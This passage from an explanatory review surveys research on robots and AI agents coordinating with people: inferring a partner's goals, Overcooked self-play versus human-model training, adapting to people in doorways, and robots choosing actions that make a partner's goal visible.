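|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
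| Stacking blocks into words (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did best only on the taxi task, which is small enough for it to solve completely. On the gems task, it did no better than chance and took 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the limited-planning method.

These tests favoured the new method because its own model had generated the inefficient paths. On paths from five real people, it was right 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words, which is encouraging for such a simple model. It had more trouble with simulated agents that planned very crudely. When those agents judged their progress only by counting unmet conditions, its accuracy on words fell to 43%. The method also still chose from a short, fixed list of goals.

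### When she is unlike the training partners

A learned policy can fail with a competent partner because the partner does things differently. The best-known evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for shared points.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent trained by playing with copies of itself (self-play) could cook with people. Self-play had produced champion Go programs, but Go is competitive, so an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In a shared kitchen, a mistake hurts both cooks, especially if the agent was counting on its partner to choose well.

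Researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and divided them into two sets. They trained a separate network to imitate the players in each set. The first network was the training partner for a new agent, and the second stood in for a person in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the stand-in. Agents trained with a population of other agents had the same trouble as the self-play agents.

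The study also included a planner that partly resembles Devin's robot. After every step, it made a new plan for both cooks, but it always assumed its partner would follow the best one. Its score fell sharply with the stand-in, apparently because people play more slowly than it assumed. Replanning corrected the plan each time but left the assumption about the partner unchanged. A planner that used the imitation of the first set of players could do even worse, because it got stuck in loops when the stand-in behaved differently from that imitation.

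The pattern was weaker with 60 real people. In three kitchens, the human-trained agent scored higher than both kinds of agent trained without human data, and in two it scored about the same as the better of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by staying out of the way of one that kept to a particular route. The stand-in couldn't adapt like this, so the simulation exaggerated the benefit of a human model.

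Training with the imitated players may have helped mainly because they were erratic and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later work supports it. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a population of self-play agents and with copies of them saved earlier in training, when they were less skilled. When paired with real people, this agent scored significantly higher than an agent trained on a human model, and people strongly preferred it.

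Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the effect of unfamiliar situations more directly. They trained agents by self-play, so no agent trained with another, but they began each game from a situation that had come up when different agents played together. The table shows how many fewer points agents scored with an agent they hadn't trained with than with a copy of themselves.

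| Kitchen | Points lost, ordinary training | Points lost, varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Varied starts removed most of the loss in Forced Coordination and more than half in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers, since an agent can do well without working out anything about its partner. Their conclusion seems right for Forced Coordination, but 60% of the loss remained in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction of travel. The strangers in these tests were also programs rather than people.

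Real players do follow different conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh designed an agent to learn several, and in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) it slightly outscored an expert human partner (p = 0.045). People also differ in their preferences, not only in skill and convention. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although it takes more moves. Training partners who all make onion soup act as a hidden goal library with one entry, and an agent trained only with them ruins her plan.

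The most recent work varies the kitchen as well as the partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained six self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with versions of these six from the early, middle and late stages of their training. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does.

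Each of 73 participants played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. It scored lower with unfamiliar programs when trained without the prediction task. But in the household tests by Szlatincsán and colleagues, predicting the partner made language-model planners worse. One difference is that those planners had to commit to a prediction before each action, whereas the new agent practised prediction during training.

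The agent also learned to roughly estimate its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was a well-trained program, relying on the partner to help fill it. With a less trained partner, it used another pot where that onion would complete a soup. It learned this distinction without a hand-written rule, but its estimate matched participants' self-reported experience only loosely, and Zhang and colleagues say it captures general skill, not what a particular partner intends. Every training partner also had the goal of delivering soup, so the results don't cover partners with other goals.

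### When she adapts to the robot

People also adapt to the robot. Someone may give it plenty of room at first and walk closer once she has seen it stop for her. In Patel and Chernova's closed-loop tests, a simulated user reacts to a robot's help. In *AToM*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) study how people's movements change over repeated encounters and model what the person expects the robot to do.

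Their robot assumes that she predicts everyone's path by solving a small game. Each player wants to reach a goal with little effort and without coming too close to the others. The solution gives two paths, the one she is likely to take and the one she expects the robot to take. Both depend on each player's top speed and preferred distance as she imagines them, which the model collects in a list of numbers, θ. The robot compares the predicted paths with the real ones and corrects θ with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that it can't measure directly. Between corrections, θ can drift:

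θ at the next step = θ now + random noise

Like the switching probability for goals, the noise stops the robot from becoming so sure of its estimate that it can't follow a change.

In a simulated doorway, a person became bolder over 15 rounds. With a common model that treats people as if forces pushed and pulled them, the robot collided with the person in seven rounds. With AToM, it waited when the person intended to go first. Ten people then each walked through a real doorway with a robot 20 times, without a collision. One always went first after the fifth round, while another went first for a while and later began to give way. The robot became faster while a person's behaviour stayed consistent.

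The trial shows that the method can work safely with real people, but without a comparison robot it doesn't show whether adapting helped. It is also unclear whether θ measures what people expect of the robot. The simulated people had no expectations, because the researchers programmed them to change speed and distance. A real person might walk faster because she has learned the route. The robot also knew where everyone was heading, and a motion-capture system tracked their positions.

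### Acting to find out what she wants

A robot can also influence what its partner does next so that her actions reveal more. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* develops this idea, which also underlies the goal-change method of Ghose and colleagues. A critical decision point is a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. The robot measures this by adding up the differences between each pair of goals:

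M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i gives the probability of each possible next action for someone with goal i, and D measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. If people would fetch a spoon next whatever their goal, M is 0. If someone making stew would put the kale in the pan with probability 0.9 and in the bowl with probability 0.1, and someone making salad would do the reverse, a common choice of D gives 0.8.

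Suppose the ingredients could still become a stew or a salad. The robot fetches an ingredient that both dishes need and leaves the kale to its partner, because adding it to the pan would be a mistake half the time. Her next move shows which dish she is making. To find such actions, the robot looks four moves ahead, considering the five most likely actions each time. It balances how widely useful its own actions are against how much it expects to learn, giving the second ten times the weight. Performance fell when the researchers removed either consideration.

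The method was tested on 30 simulated recipes, averaging 18.7 steps, and on two recipes with a real robot arm. Information gain is a method for reducing uncertainty as fast as possible, and Bayesian Delegation infers the goal but is not designed to influence the person.

| Method | Extra steps, simulation | Extra steps, real smoothie | Extra steps, real parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points with full history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
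| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The simulated robot made its last wrong guess about halfway through a recipe, yet wasted less than one step on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from actions that are useful whatever the goal, as with BALI. Choosing actions by information gain worked less well because the robot could take an action that narrowed down the goals but helped with none of the likely ones.

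The same idea worked in hide-and-seek, where the partner has a reason to conceal the goal. A robot seeker briefly showed itself to drive the hider towards a junction, then moved out of view so the hider would return to its planned route and reveal it. With real robots, the seeker needed about 27 steps to catch a hider controlled by a researcher. Random search took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing the hider took 24 steps longer.

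The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change goals. A slip at a decision point could be especially misleading, because the robot has arranged for its inference to depend heavily on that one action and would treat the slip as strong evidence for the wrong dish. The goal-change method relaxes these assumptions but also needs a complete list of goals.

The burden on the person is also mostly unmeasured. The cooking study counts extra steps, and a researcher played the human in both trials with the real arm. A cook might be glad to make the choices while the robot fetches and carries, or she might be irritated that it leaves the kale for her instead of asking. The researchers note that speech isn't always practical and suggest combining it with their method in future. None of the robots in the comparison could ask questions, though in a quiet kitchen, asking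 "Pan or bowl?" might be less trouble for both the cook and the robot.
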